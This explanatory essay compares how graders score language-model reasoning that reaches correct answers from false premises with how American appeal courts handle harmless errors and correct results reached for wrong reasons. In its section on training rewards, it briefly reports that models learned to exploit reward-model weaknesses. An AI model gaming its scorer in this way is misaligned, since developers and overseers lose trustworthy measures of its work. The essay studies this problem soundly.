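# Grading AI reasoning when flawed premises still reach correct answers

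## What it means for a right answer to rest on a false premise

When a language model works through a problem in writing, a grader can score both the final answer and the reasoning that leads to it. The two usually agree, but sometimes the answer is right and the reasoning contains a mistake, and the grader has to decide how much the mistake should count. Teachers face this problem when they mark homework, and appeal courts face a version of it when a trial judge erred but the verdict may still be correct. The decision matters more for AI because developers use grades to train models as well as to test them.

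For example, a model is asked how many packs of 12 pens a teacher should buy to give each of 40 pupils one pen. It misreads the pack size as 11, divides 40 by 11 to get 3.64, and rounds up to 4. The answer is right because the correct calculation, 40/12 = 3.33, also rounds up to 4. With 45 pupils, the same misreading would give 45/11 = 4.09 and an answer of 5, when 4 packs would be enough. Current models rarely make mistakes on problems this easy, but a small problem makes every step easy to see.

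The model's only mistake was misreading the pack size. If packs did hold 11 pens, dividing by 11 and rounding up would be the right method. With 40 pupils, the error doesn't change the answer because 3.33 and 3.64 both round up to 4. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a model computes x = −5 when the true value is 5 but still answers correctly because the question asks for |x|. Taking an absolute value removes a sign error whatever the number, whereas rounding up hides the misread pack size for only some class sizes.

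### Four combinations of answer and reasoning

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or unsound, which makes four combinations. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts a model's solutions to maths and coding problems into these four groups and names each one. The table illustrates each group with an example about pens.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
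|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 40 pupils, packs of 12: 3.33, round up, answer 4 ("near ideal") | 40 pupils, packs misread as 11: 3.64, round up, answer 4 ("lucky guess") |
| **Wrong answer** | 40 pupils, packs of 12: 3.33, round up to 4, then a slip puts 3 on the answer line ("near-miss") | 45 pupils, packs misread as 11: 4.09, round up, answer 5 ("fully bad") |

In logic, the near-miss cell should be empty, because a sound argument has true premises and valid steps, so its conclusion must be true. In practice, the cell holds solutions that go wrong at the very end. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) leave it out of *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They built sets of maths solutions for the other three combinations to see how well models and people grade them.

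Grading is hard when a right answer comes with unsound reasoning, and the rest of this discussion is about these flawed but correct solutions. The literature has no settled name for them. Mang and colleagues call them false positives, while Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) use the term "trace errors" in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. "Lucky guess" doesn't describe the pens example well, because the model didn't guess but followed a sensible method from a wrong number.

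*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "flawed positive" as a solution in which the model's answer â matches the reference answer a\*, but at least one of the steps x₁, …, xₙ is logically invalid. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives made up 20 to 40 per cent of all correct solutions from three openly available models, as judged by a fourth model.

This definition doesn't require the bad step to have affected the answer, so it covers an error in a side remark as well as one in the main argument. Read strictly, it may not even cover the pens example, where the inferences are valid but a starting premise is false.

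### False premises, bad inferences and missing reasons

The word "unsound" can cover different kinds of failure. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of methods for judging written reasoning, separates several ways a step can fail, and three of them matter here.

A false premise is a step that misstates the facts of the problem. In Lee and Hockenmaier's example, a solution gives the drummer Buddy Rich's birthplace as Chicago, but the document supplied with the question gives it as New York. Giving the pack size as 11 pens is the same kind of error.

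An invalid inference starts from true statements and draws a conclusion that does not follow from them. Suppose earlier steps establish that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76. A step concluding that he died in 1965 is invalid, because the two facts give 1955. In the pen problem, a model makes an invalid inference if it reads the pack size correctly, miscalculates 40/12 as 3.5, and rounds up to 4.

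In the remaining case, the claim is true but the solution gives no reason for it. A solution that states "the class needs 4 packs" with no working contains nothing false. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. They treat this as a failure of coherence and admit that judging it is partly subjective. Two teams that annotated the same science explanations disagreed over whether the step "A part of something is present in that something" was necessary.

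These failures need different checks. A grader can catch a false premise by going back to the question, and an invalid inference by redoing the step. For a missing reason, the grader has to judge how much explanation a reader should get. A false premise is also easy to miss, because everything built on it can be faultless. A grader who checks only whether each line follows from the lines before it will suspect only the first line of the pen solution and pass the rest.

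Sun and colleagues' test set shows how similar the categories can be. They create one kind of flawed solution by deleting a needed fact from the question and leaving the worked solution unchanged, so that it relies on a fabricated premise, one the question no longer supplies. They create another kind by deleting an essential step from the solution, which also leaves a gap but doesn't introduce a fabricated premise.

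The premises discussed so far are ones the model introduces. The question itself can also be flawed, and then the right response is to refuse it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests 14 models on physically impossible mechanics problems.

### Traces, grades and rewards

A model's trace, often called a chain of thought, is the reasoning it writes before or with its answer. In the pens example, the trace is the line that gives the pack size, the division and the rounding.

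Outcome grading scores a solution only on its final answer. The grader, usually a short program, compares the answer with an answer key, finds 4 in both places and gives full marks. Process grading scores the steps, sometimes along with the final answer, and a competent process grader would mark the line about packs of 11 as wrong. Outcome grading takes little effort when an answer key exists, while process grading needs a person or a model able to follow the argument.

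Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early comparison of the two approaches as ways of training a model, using grade-school word problems much like the one about pens. They measured errors behind right answers separately from wrong answers because, as is still true, an answer key can be used to filter out bad reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. Where no simple rule can do the scoring, developers train a second model to do it, called a reward model. In the textbook distinction, as given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an outcome reward model scores the finished solution, and a process reward model also scores partial solutions, step by step.

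Maths and programming tasks often need no reward model. A program can check whether the model's number equals the true one, or whether its code passes a set of tests, and give a reward of 1 or 0. This is usually called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, notes that such rewards are less noisy than human preferences but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

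The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how its researchers had a model attempt each question 16 times, checked each final answer, and trained the model towards the attempts that scored above average for that question. They gave equal weight to accuracy and correct formatting in the reward, and deliberately placed no constraint on the reasoning. They avoided using a reward model to score these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such scorers' weaknesses during long training runs. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

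So the method works, and it gives a solution with packs of 11 the same reward as one with packs of 12. DeepSeek later trained a verifier to grade whole proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), with the stated aim of moving beyond rewards based only on the final answer.

### What the grade is for

FindLaw's *Error*, a legal dictionary entry, distinguishes harmless errors from reversible ones. A harmless error affects neither the result of the trial nor the parties' substantial rights, so it does not justify overturning the judgment. A reversible error is substantial and prejudicial enough that the appeal court should overturn the judgment. In grading, a solution with a harmless error is still acceptable, while a reversible error is grounds for rejecting it.

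The misread pack size could be either of the two, depending on what the grader wants the grade for, and there are at least three possibilities.

A grade may be meant to measure ability, in which case the examiner cares about this solution mainly as evidence of how the model would do on problems it has not yet seen. A right answer alone is weak evidence of that. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) points out that a model can produce the same correct answer by recalling a memorised text, by loosely associating words, or by working through the problem, and that the score does not reveal which. The misreading counts against the model because it would show up if there were 45 pupils, but how much it matters depends on the ability being tested. The trace is fairly good evidence that the model can handle division and remainders, though the model has failed if the test is of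 careful reading.

When a grade is also used to train the model, Ding and colleagues found that the best way to score a flawed solution with a correct answer depends on the stage of training. Early on, a model can seldom produce a fully correct solution to a hard problem, so rewarding flawed solutions that reach the correct answer gives it more successes to learn from and speeds progress. Later, when the model can do better, the same reward perpetuates flawed reasoning. In one run, accuracy climbed steadily while the share of flawed solutions stayed at about 30 per cent. When they instead scored flawed solutions as wrong, the model improved more slowly at the start but ended up better at competition problems.

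Or someone may need to decide whether to rely on the answer. The teacher buying pens for 40 pupils wants a number, and the number is right, so the error is harmless for that purchase. But if she also reads the trace to see how many pens will be left over, she will expect 4 spare pens (4 × 11 − 40) and find 8. Nwadike and colleagues warn that one wrong step can spoil later use of a trace in this way even though the answer was correct. They mention debugging, teaching, and software agents that act on intermediate results. A pupil who studies the solution to learn the method is in a similar position.

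### Do the reasons matter at all?

Researchers disagree about how much a model's reasons matter when its answer is right. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, reports several of their views. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things". But she says the importance of understanding the process depends on the case. Her example is AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out and seems to work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

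Much of this disagreement seems to come from different purposes. Bubeck is thinking of useful scientific results, which people can often check afterwards. Mitchell also worries about fields where no such check exists and users may have to rely mostly on the reasoning. Linzen is judging ability, and the pen solution fails that standard when there are 45 pupils.

Choosing a purpose for the grading does not settle whether a trace records how the model reached its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that it often does not, and compares the trace to mumbling to jog one's memory. In 2025 his group replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Another team, from Northeastern University and Berkeley, found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in openly available models had minimal causal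 effect on the answers. If Kambhampati is right about a given model, the line about packs of 11 is still false, but a grader cannot conclude that the answer rested on it.

Bubeck thinks OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and he dismisses some of the critical findings, by researchers at Apple, as a quirk of obsolete models. Outsiders cannot easily test this on the strongest systems because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces. Some evidence supports the optimistic view. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models, whereas an earlier study found that it grew with size. A smaller gap would make correct answers with flawed reasoning rarer, but graders would still have to decide how to treat those that remain.

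Nwadike and colleagues take a middle position that seems the most workable. They accept that a trace can misrepresent what produced the answer, and they treat this as something to measure case by case, by altering a step that should change the answer and checking whether it does.

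## How appeal courts decide whether an error was harmless

Appeal judges read the trial record rather than retry the case. They decide whether the trial judge or the prosecutor broke a rule and, if so, whether the conviction should stand anyway. American courts choose among several tests for that second decision, depending on the kind of error, whether the defence objected at the time, and how late the complaint comes.

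English appeal courts of the early nineteenth century reversed for almost any departure from procedure, and American courts later did much the same. Wetmore's *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity* (2026) describes how Parliament tried to stop the practice in 1873 and again in 1907, but English judges largely continued it. In many American jurisdictions, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), "criminal trial became a game for sowing reversible error in the record". Congress responded in 1919 by telling federal courts to ignore technical errors that did not affect the parties' "substantial rights". By 1967 all fifty states had a harmless-error rule.

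### The order of the questions

The court first decides whether there was an error at all. For some rights, this includes judging whether the alleged error affected the outcome. A defendant who complains that his lawyer was incompetent, or that the prosecution hid evidence in his favour, has to show a reasonable probability that the trial would otherwise have ended differently. If he does, the court doesn't then ask whether the error was harmless, because it has already found that it wasn't.

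The court then checks whether the defence objected at trial. An objection gives the trial judge a chance to correct the mistake, and a defendant who did not object faces a harder test on appeal. The court next classifies the error, which determines the test and usually the burden of proof.

| Situation | What the appeal court asks | Who has to persuade it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural error, with an objection | Nothing about effect: the conviction falls | The defendant, but only that the error happened |
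| Breach of the Constitution during the trial, on direct appeal | Is it clear beyond reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict? | The prosecution |
| Breach of an ordinary rule, on direct appeal | Is there fair assurance that the error did not substantially sway the verdict? | Usually the prosecution |
| Breach of the Constitution, when a federal court reviews a state conviction after the appeals are over | Did the error have a substantial and injurious effect on the verdict? | Mostly the prisoner, who has to show actual prejudice |
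| No objection at trial | Was the error plain, did it affect substantial rights, and did it seriously damage the fairness, integrity or reputation of the proceedings? | The defendant |

After a reversal, the prosecution can usually try the defendant again, though a few violations, such as denying a speedy trial, rule out a retrial. Courts can consider the combined effect of errors. A poor jury instruction and an improper remark by the prosecutor may each be too small to matter but together make the trial unfair.

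### Errors that may have swayed the jury

The test for ordinary errors comes from *Kotteakos*. A broker named Simon Brown obtained government-insured home-improvement loans for clients who meant to spend the money on other things. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but the evidence showed at least eight separate ones, and most of their members had no link to each other except Brown. The trial judge told the jurors that there was one conspiracy and that they could count any member's acts and statements against all the others. The jury convicted seven people.

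The court of appeals agreed that the judge was wrong but upheld the convictions, partly because guilt was "so manifest". The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Rutledge wrote that appeal judges must consider "the impact of the thing done wrong on the minds of other men", rather than decide for themselves whether the defendant is guilty or guess whether a second jury would convict. If they are sure that the error had no influence or only a very slight one, the verdict stands. They must overturn it if they cannot say "with fair assurance" that the error did not substantially sway the judgment, even when the evidence unaffected by the error would have been enough to convict.

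The strength of the other evidence still matters under this test, because it helps judges work out how the error affected the jury. The same improper testimony could tip a close case but make no difference in a one-sided one. The scale of the error matters too. In 1935 the Court had excused the same mistake in a counterfeiting case with two conspiracies and four people. With eight conspiracies and 32 defendants, it thought the danger that jurors would transfer guilt from one person to another was too great.

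Rutledge refused to set a general presumption about which side must prove whether an error was harmful. He relied on a congressional report that put the burden on the complaining party if the error was technical, and on the party defending the verdict if the error would naturally do harm.

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a stricter test for breaches of the Constitution in *Chapman v. California* (1967). A California jury had convicted Ruth Elizabeth Chapman and Thomas LeRoy Teale of robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender. Neither testified. The prosecutor repeatedly mentioned their silence in his argument, telling jurors, for example, that only the defendants could explain why Chapman had bought two pistols. The judge told the jurors they could hold that silence against the defendants. State law allowed this at the time, but before the appeal the Supreme Court ruled in another case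 that such comments and instructions violated the right not to testify against oneself.

California's highest court acknowledged the violation but upheld the convictions, calling the evidence against Teale overwhelming. Chapman and Teale argued that any breach of the Constitution should mean automatic reversal. The US Supreme Court rejected both positions. It accepted that some constitutional errors are too small to justify a new trial, but held that the side that benefited from the error must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the verdict. The state could not do so. The circumstantial evidence was reasonably strong, but fair-minded jurors might have acquitted if they had not heard what the Court called a "machine-gun repetition of a denial of constitutional rights".

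The two tests differ in how much influence a court will tolerate and how sure it has to be. Under *Kotteakos*, an error that slightly affected the jury can be harmless, while under *Chapman* a reasonable possibility that the error contributed to the conviction is enough to reverse it. The stricter *Chapman* rule has an uncertain legal basis because the Court never explained how it related to the existing harmless-error statute. In *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited*, Greabe (2016) reports that some commentators treat the rule as a constitutional requirement and others as judge-made law built around the Constitution.

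### Complaints that come late

When a state prisoner's ordinary appeals are over, he can still ask a federal court to review his conviction by petitioning for habeas corpus, a process called collateral review. In *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993), the prosecutor had attacked the defendant's testimony by citing his silence after the police read him his rights. This error was similar to the one in *Chapman*, and on direct appeal the state would have had to prove it harmless beyond a reasonable doubt.

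On collateral review, the Court applied the weaker *Kotteakos* test instead. That test required the error to have had a "substantial and injurious effect or influence" on the jury, so a reasonable possibility that it contributed to the verdict was no longer enough. Brecht lost because the improper remarks were few and the evidence against him was strong. As Wetmore recounts, the Court made the change because state courts had already reviewed the conviction and deserved respect, judgments have to become final at some point, and retrying a case years later is hard.

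Congress further limited federal review of state convictions in 1996. If a state court has already found the error harmless, the prisoner now also has to show that this finding was so unreasonable that no fair-minded judge could agree with it. A prosecutor's remark that would justify reversal on direct appeal can therefore be ruled harmless in federal review ten years later, although its effect on the jury hasn't changed.

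In *United States v. Olano* (1993), the trial judge let two alternate jurors sit in on the jury's deliberations, contrary to the federal rules, and the defence did not object. When there was no objection at trial, the burden shifts to the defendant, who must show that the error was plain and that it affected his substantial rights, which normally means that it affected the outcome. Even then, the appeal court corrects the error only if it seriously affects the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings. The defendants in *Olano* lost because they could not show that the alternates had influenced anyone.

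Many of these cases depend on who bears the burden of proof, because there is no record of what the jurors were thinking and little other evidence of whether the error influenced them. If the record doesn't show whether the error mattered, the prosecution loses under *Chapman* but the defendant does under *Olano*.

### Errors that need no proof of effect

In *Chapman* the Court mentioned three violations that could never be harmless: using a coerced confession, denying the defendant a lawyer, and putting him before a biased judge. It did not explain what they had in common until *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), when it also took coerced confessions off the list.

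Fulminante confessed to a murder to Sarivola, a fellow inmate and informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners. He later confessed again to the woman who became Sarivola's wife. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the first confession was coerced, that the *Chapman* test applied to it, and that admitting it had not been harmless. Without it, jurors might have disbelieved the second confession, since the wife had a motive to lie to win favourable treatment for herself and her husband. The first confession had also led the trial court to admit evidence of Sarivola's links to organised crime, which made Fulminante look like a man who sought out criminals.

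Chief Justice Rehnquist's part of the opinion divided constitutional errors into two classes. A trial error happens while the parties are presenting the case to the jury, so judges can weigh it against the rest of the evidence. A structural error affects the framework of the trial itself, so the appeal court overturns the conviction without asking whether the error changed the result. Few errors are structural, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Neder v. United States* (1999) lists the complete denial of a lawyer, a biased judge, racial discrimination in choosing a grand jury, refusing to let a defendant represent himself, closing the trial to the public, and a faulty instruction on reasonable doubt.

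In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), a case about a courtroom closed during jury selection, the Court gave its reasons for exempting such errors from the usual inquiry. One was that an error's effect sometimes can't be measured. If a judge wrongly prevents a defendant from hiring the lawyer he wants, the appeal court would have to imagine how a different lawyer would have run the whole trial, which the Court had called "a speculative inquiry into what might have occurred in an alternate universe" in an earlier case.

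In other cases the right has a purpose besides preventing wrongful convictions. A defendant who represents himself will often do worse than a lawyer would, but the law lets him because the choice is his. If he is denied that choice, it would make little sense to refuse him a remedy just because a lawyer served him better. The Court also exempted errors that always make a trial unfair, such as refusing a lawyer to someone who cannot afford one. An error can be exempt for more than one of these reasons.

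The reasons for treating an error as structural can overlap. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), a judge who should have stepped aside because of a risk of bias took part in a decision in which his vote was not needed. The Court still found the error structural, because the judge might have persuaded his colleagues in private and his presence damaged the standing of the whole court.

Under this approach, courts classify the type of error, not the individual case. In *Neder*, the Supreme Court held that an error is either structural or not, regardless of what happened at a particular trial. Some convictions will therefore be overturned because of errors that didn't affect the outcome. Courts accept this result for only a few types of error, and the Supreme Court has avoided adding many more.

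### This jury's verdict or any rational jury's verdict

*Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993) added faulty instructions on reasonable doubt to the list of errors that can never be harmless, and it is the source of the strictest account of what "harmless" means. The trial judge had described the burden of proof in terms the Supreme Court had already ruled unconstitutional. Louisiana's highest court called the mistake harmless given the evidence against Sullivan, as The Christian Science Monitor's *A Principle Upheld* (1993) reported, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

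Justice Scalia argued that an appeal court must ask whether this jury's guilty verdict was surely not due to the error, not whether another jury would have convicted in a trial without it. If the jurors never had a correct account of reasonable doubt, they never found Sullivan guilty beyond reasonable doubt, so there was no valid verdict for the judges to examine. The judges could only say that a properly instructed jury would have convicted, which would replace the jury's finding with their own.

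Six years later the Court took a different approach in *Neder*. Ellis Neder, a lawyer and property developer, had made millions from fraudulent bank loans and left more than $5 million of income off his tax returns. To convict him of tax fraud, a jury had to find that the false statements were material, meaning roughly that they could influence the tax authorities. The judge decided that question himself and told the jurors they did not need to consider it. Neder objected, and everyone later agreed that the judge had been wrong.

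Neder relied on *Sullivan*, arguing that there was no complete verdict to review because the jury had made no finding on one element of the crime. The Supreme Court conceded that part of the reasoning in *Sullivan* supported him, but rejected the argument. It reasoned that a bad definition of reasonable doubt undermines everything the jury found, whereas this error affected only one element. The Court asked whether it was clear beyond reasonable doubt that a rational jury would have convicted without the error. Neder had never disputed that the unreported millions were material. His defence was that the money was not income because he meant to repay the loans. A new trial would have gone over that defence again, although the first jury had received proper instructions on it.

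The Court rejected the objection that the judges had made themselves a second jury. It said they were only checking whether the record contained evidence that could rationally support the opposite finding on the missing element. If Neder had contested materiality and offered such evidence, the error would not have been harmless. Justice Scalia dissented on this part of the case, joined by Justices Souter and Ginsburg.

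The facts of *Neder* make the result easy to accept. The approach is more controversial when courts apply it to the whole question of guilt instead of an undisputed point, and uphold a conviction because the remaining evidence looks overwhelming. That can conflict with *Sullivan*.

A warehouse clerk is on trial for stealing a crate of watches. A camera filmed her loading the crate into her car, and police found the watches in her flat. The judge also lets the jury hear a confession that police obtained unconstitutionally, by continuing to question her after she had asked for a lawyer. After two hours the jurors ask to hear the confession again. They convict her ten minutes later.

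A judge following *Sullivan* would reverse the conviction, because the confession seems to have been decisive for these jurors and the prosecution cannot prove that it contributed nothing to the verdict. A judge who asks whether the remaining evidence proves guilt would uphold the conviction, because the film and the watches are still in evidence and the defendant has offered no innocent explanation for either.

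The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the judge wrongly admits the confession as a written exhibit, but the clerk forgets to give it to the jury and nobody mentions it. The only other evidence is one hesitant witness. The confession could not have affected the verdict, so the error is harmless under *Sullivan*. A court that excused errors only when the remaining evidence was overwhelming would have to reverse.

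Judges sometimes mix these approaches. In *Neder* the Court used *Chapman*'s wording, saying that the error "did not contribute to the verdict obtained", but it reached that conclusion by considering what a rational jury would have done. Wetmore thinks the Supreme Court's settled method is to ask how much weight the jury probably gave the tainted material in light of the whole record. He regards the Court's occasional appeals to overwhelming evidence as a return to the "correct result" test that the Court rejected in *Chapman*. He also cites scholars who see little difference between the standards as courts apply them, so the table above separates the standards more clearly than courts do.

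### Wrongful convictions and the case for finality

Wetmore's main criticism is that appeal courts have drifted from asking how an error affected the jury to asking whether they themselves think the defendant is guilty. He argues that these courts are often too confident about guilt. Most of his evidence comes from Brandon Garrett's 2008 study of 200 convicted people who were cleared by DNA tests after serving an average of twelve years.

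Among people whose cases produced a written decision, 32 per cent had a court rule that an error was harmless. For 16 per cent, a court found a claim valid but refused relief because the error was harmless. This happened in about a third of the sixty cases in which a court found merit in a claim.

An Oklahoma jury convicted Ron Williamson of murder in 1988. The case against him included hair comparisons, informants, and a statement about a dream that prosecutors presented as a confession. The state appeal court treated the trial errors as harmless because it thought other evidence, including the supposed confession, supported the verdict. Williamson spent eleven years on death row before DNA tests cleared him and identified one of the prosecution's main witnesses as the killer.

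In Christopher Tapp's case, an Idaho court agreed that police had taken several of his statements in violation of his rights, but found the error harmless partly because he had repeated his admissions in later interviews. Yet the Supreme Court had recognized in *Fulminante* that a second confession could depend on a first one for its credibility. DNA from the scene already excluded Tapp, and he was fully cleared in 2019 after genetic genealogy led police to the man responsible.

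Wetmore's explanation for such mistakes seems right. A court that sets aside the tainted item and weighs the remaining evidence assumes that the rest is independent of that item, which is often false. Once a witness has picked out a suspect, police may press the suspect harder for a confession, and a confession can make other witnesses surer of their identifications. The resulting evidence may look overwhelming even though much of it resulted from the original error. Harmless-error review gives judges little reason to reconstruct how the investigation developed.

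The statistics prove less than Wetmore sometimes suggests. In James Tillman's case, a Connecticut court found that any error in the jury instruction about eyewitness identification would not have changed the outcome. DNA later proved Tillman innocent. Wetmore concludes that the errors at trial had helped to convict him, but the DNA result cannot establish that, because a jury with perfect instructions might have believed the same mistaken witness. Tillman's innocence does show that a court can badly misjudge the strength of a case. This is a strong objection to upholding convictions on the ground that guilt seems clear, but a much weaker objection to asking whether a particular error influenced the jury.

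The 200 cases are also unusual, because DNA can settle identity only when the offender left biological material and someone preserved it, which mostly happens in rapes and murders. The percentages also don't measure how often harmless-error rulings keep innocent people in prison, because they leave out guilty defendants who received the same rulings.

The doctrine's defenders argue that it keeps verdicts final and avoids the burden of retrials. A retrial takes up court time and requires witnesses to testify again, though some may have died or forgotten what they saw. If every error led to a retrial, guilty defendants would gain from errors that had done them no harm, and lawyers would have a reason to collect errors instead of preventing them. American courts had this problem before 1919. Wetmore accepts that avoiding costly retrials is part of the doctrine's appeal, especially when the defendant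 is probably guilty.

These arguments are good reasons to have some harmless-error rule, but they don't settle which one. A court can excuse a trivial slip under *Sullivan* too. The extra retrials would come from cases like the warehouse clerk's, where the error probably influenced the jury but a second jury would probably also convict. Retrying her would cost a good deal and might change nothing. But wrongful convictions also do harm. In 74 of Garrett's 200 cases, DNA testing also led to the real offender, who had gone unpunished for that crime because someone else was convicted of it.

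Wetmore does not propose abolishing the doctrine. He suggests that appeal courts could send doubtful cases back for a hearing on how much the error mattered and how reliable the remaining evidence is, particularly when that evidence includes kinds that often lead to wrongful convictions. He is also interested in a proposal for jurors to rate the importance of disputed evidence on a form after the verdict. This would give appeal judges some direct information about how much that evidence influenced the jurors, although jurors may not know what swayed them. He warns that a stricter test could backfire, because judges who find it harder to call an error harmless may be less willing to admit that there was an error.

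### Errors made by AI tools in criminal cases

Courts may find it even harder to judge the effect of an error when it comes from software. Aidid (2026) argues in *Harmless AI Error* that AI tools used in criminal proceedings make different mistakes from people because they process information differently. A large language model, for example, turns words into numbers and back. The resulting errors can be hard to predict or even notice, and their technical nature may hide a breach of the defendant's rights.

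Aidid proposes an "AI error threshold", with arbitrariness as the dividing line. Errors below it would go through ordinary harmless-error review, while those above it would receive scrutiny close to that given to structural errors. The proposal does not depend on AI being less accurate than human judgment overall, which Aidid treats as an open question.

The proposal fits best with the reason in *Weaver* that some errors' effects are too hard to measure. If a program wrongly links a suspect to a crime and nobody can reconstruct why, a court will struggle to tell how much the mistake shaped the investigation and the evidence that followed. But many AI errors are easy to trace. If a transcription program gets a date wrong and the original recording survives, a court can compare the two and judge the effect in the usual way. Treating that error as structural because software made it would bring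 back the automatic reversals that harmless-error rules were meant to end.

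## How courts treat a right result reached for a wrong reason

A judge can follow correct procedure and decide for the side that deserved to win, but for a bad reason, such as a statute that doesn't apply. This resembles the misread pack of pens more than a tainted confession does, because the mistake is in the reasoning itself. Since the stated reason fails, the appeal court has to decide whether another reason can support the result. Mondaq's *To Err Is Human*, a guide to Florida appeals, treats such a reason as a ground for upholding a decision, separate from harmless error.

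American courts usually uphold a lower court's decision that rests on a wrong reason if they can find a sound one. If a government agency made the decision, they usually send it back for the agency to reconsider, even if they can think of a better reason themselves.

### Upholding a court's decision on other grounds

The leading federal example is a tax case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937). In 1929 a Wisconsin company paid a shareholder named Gowran a dividend of about 533 preferred shares. Three months later it bought them back for $53,371.50. Gowran reported about half of that sum as a capital gain. The tax commissioner treated the full amount as ordinary income and billed him for another $5,831.67.

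The commissioner gave three different reasons for that bill. He first argued that the company had redeemed the shares, which would have made the payment a taxable dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard such disputes, found that the company had bought them. He then argued that the stock dividend was taxable because it had changed Gowran's stake in the company, and the Board upheld the bill for that reason. The Board was wrong, because a statute exempted all stock dividends. In the court of appeals, the commissioner added that Gowran had paid nothing for the shares, so everything he received for them was profit. That court rejected the argument, but the Supreme Court accepted it.

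The Board had therefore approved the right bill for the wrong reason. The Court called it a settled rule that judges must uphold a correct decision "although the lower court relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason".

Most American courts follow this rule, but Florida's call it the "tipsy coachman" rule, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Tipsy Coachman Rule" (in Florida)* explains. The name comes from Oliver Goldsmith's 1774 poem *Retaliation*, which describes a man whose conduct was right although his arguments were wrong, and compares him to a drunken coachman whose carriage still gets home. Georgia's highest court quoted the lines in 1879. Florida's highest court quoted them in 1963 when it approved a workers' compensation decision by an official who had used the wrong statute, according to JD Supra's *New Twists On Florida's 'Tipsy Coachman' Doctrine*.

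The rule saves time when the appeal judges can work out the proper ground themselves, because sending the case back would only make the lower court issue the same decision again. But while they can supply a missing legal argument, they can't supply missing facts. Shutts' *Tipsy Coachman Doctrine*, a law firm's guide, quotes a 2002 Florida ruling that the trial record must contain some support for the new theory.

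Suppose a judge dismisses a builder's claim for an unpaid bill because she wrongly believes the contract had to be in writing. If the builder admits that he sued two years after the legal deadline, the appeal court can uphold the dismissal for that reason. If the two sides disagree about the dates and the trial court never decided who was right, the appeal court can't uphold the dismissal by choosing the dates that support it. In *Gowran* the Court dealt with this risk by letting Gowran ask the lower court for a chance to prove further facts, since he had not had to answer the winning argument before the Board.

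The side that won also can't use a better argument to win more than it did the first time. In *Helvering v. Pfeiffer* (1937), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day, the commissioner wanted to tax another $200,000 with the argument that had succeeded against Gowran. The Court refused to consider the argument because the Board had ruled that this money was not taxable and he had not appealed that ruling.

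### Judging an agency by its own reasons

The rule for agencies comes from two Supreme Court decisions about the same company. Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve its reorganisation. While the SEC considered a series of plans between 1937 and 1940, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. Under the last plan, those shares would have become more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The SEC approved the plan only after it was changed to make the managers give up the shares for what they had paid, plus 4 per cent interest.

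The SEC accepted that the managers had been honest, disclosed everything and paid a fair price, but it ruled against them because it thought courts had long forbidden people in their position to make such purchases. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC had misread the case law, which contained no such ban.

The SEC then made a better argument. It said that managers largely control the timing and terms of a reorganisation, so their trading during one can be harmful even if each purchase is fair, and that it had the experience to recognise this. Justice Frankfurter agreed that the SEC could consider this, but it had not relied on this reasoning when it made the order. The judges could not make the decision for the SEC, because Congress had asked the SEC to judge what was fair to investors. Frankfurter wrote that "a judicial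 judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment". The Court sent the case back, or remanded it.

Justice Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million after the reorganisation. He thought the SEC's objection to this was clear enough and that the Court was only asking the SEC to "use more words".

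He was right to expect the same result. The SEC reconsidered and again refused to treat the managers like other shareholders, this time based on its own experience with reorganisations. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in an opinion by Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent. The managers argued that their 1943 victory entitled them to the shares, but the Court disagreed. In its first decision, it had rejected only the SEC's reason and left open whether the order could be justified.

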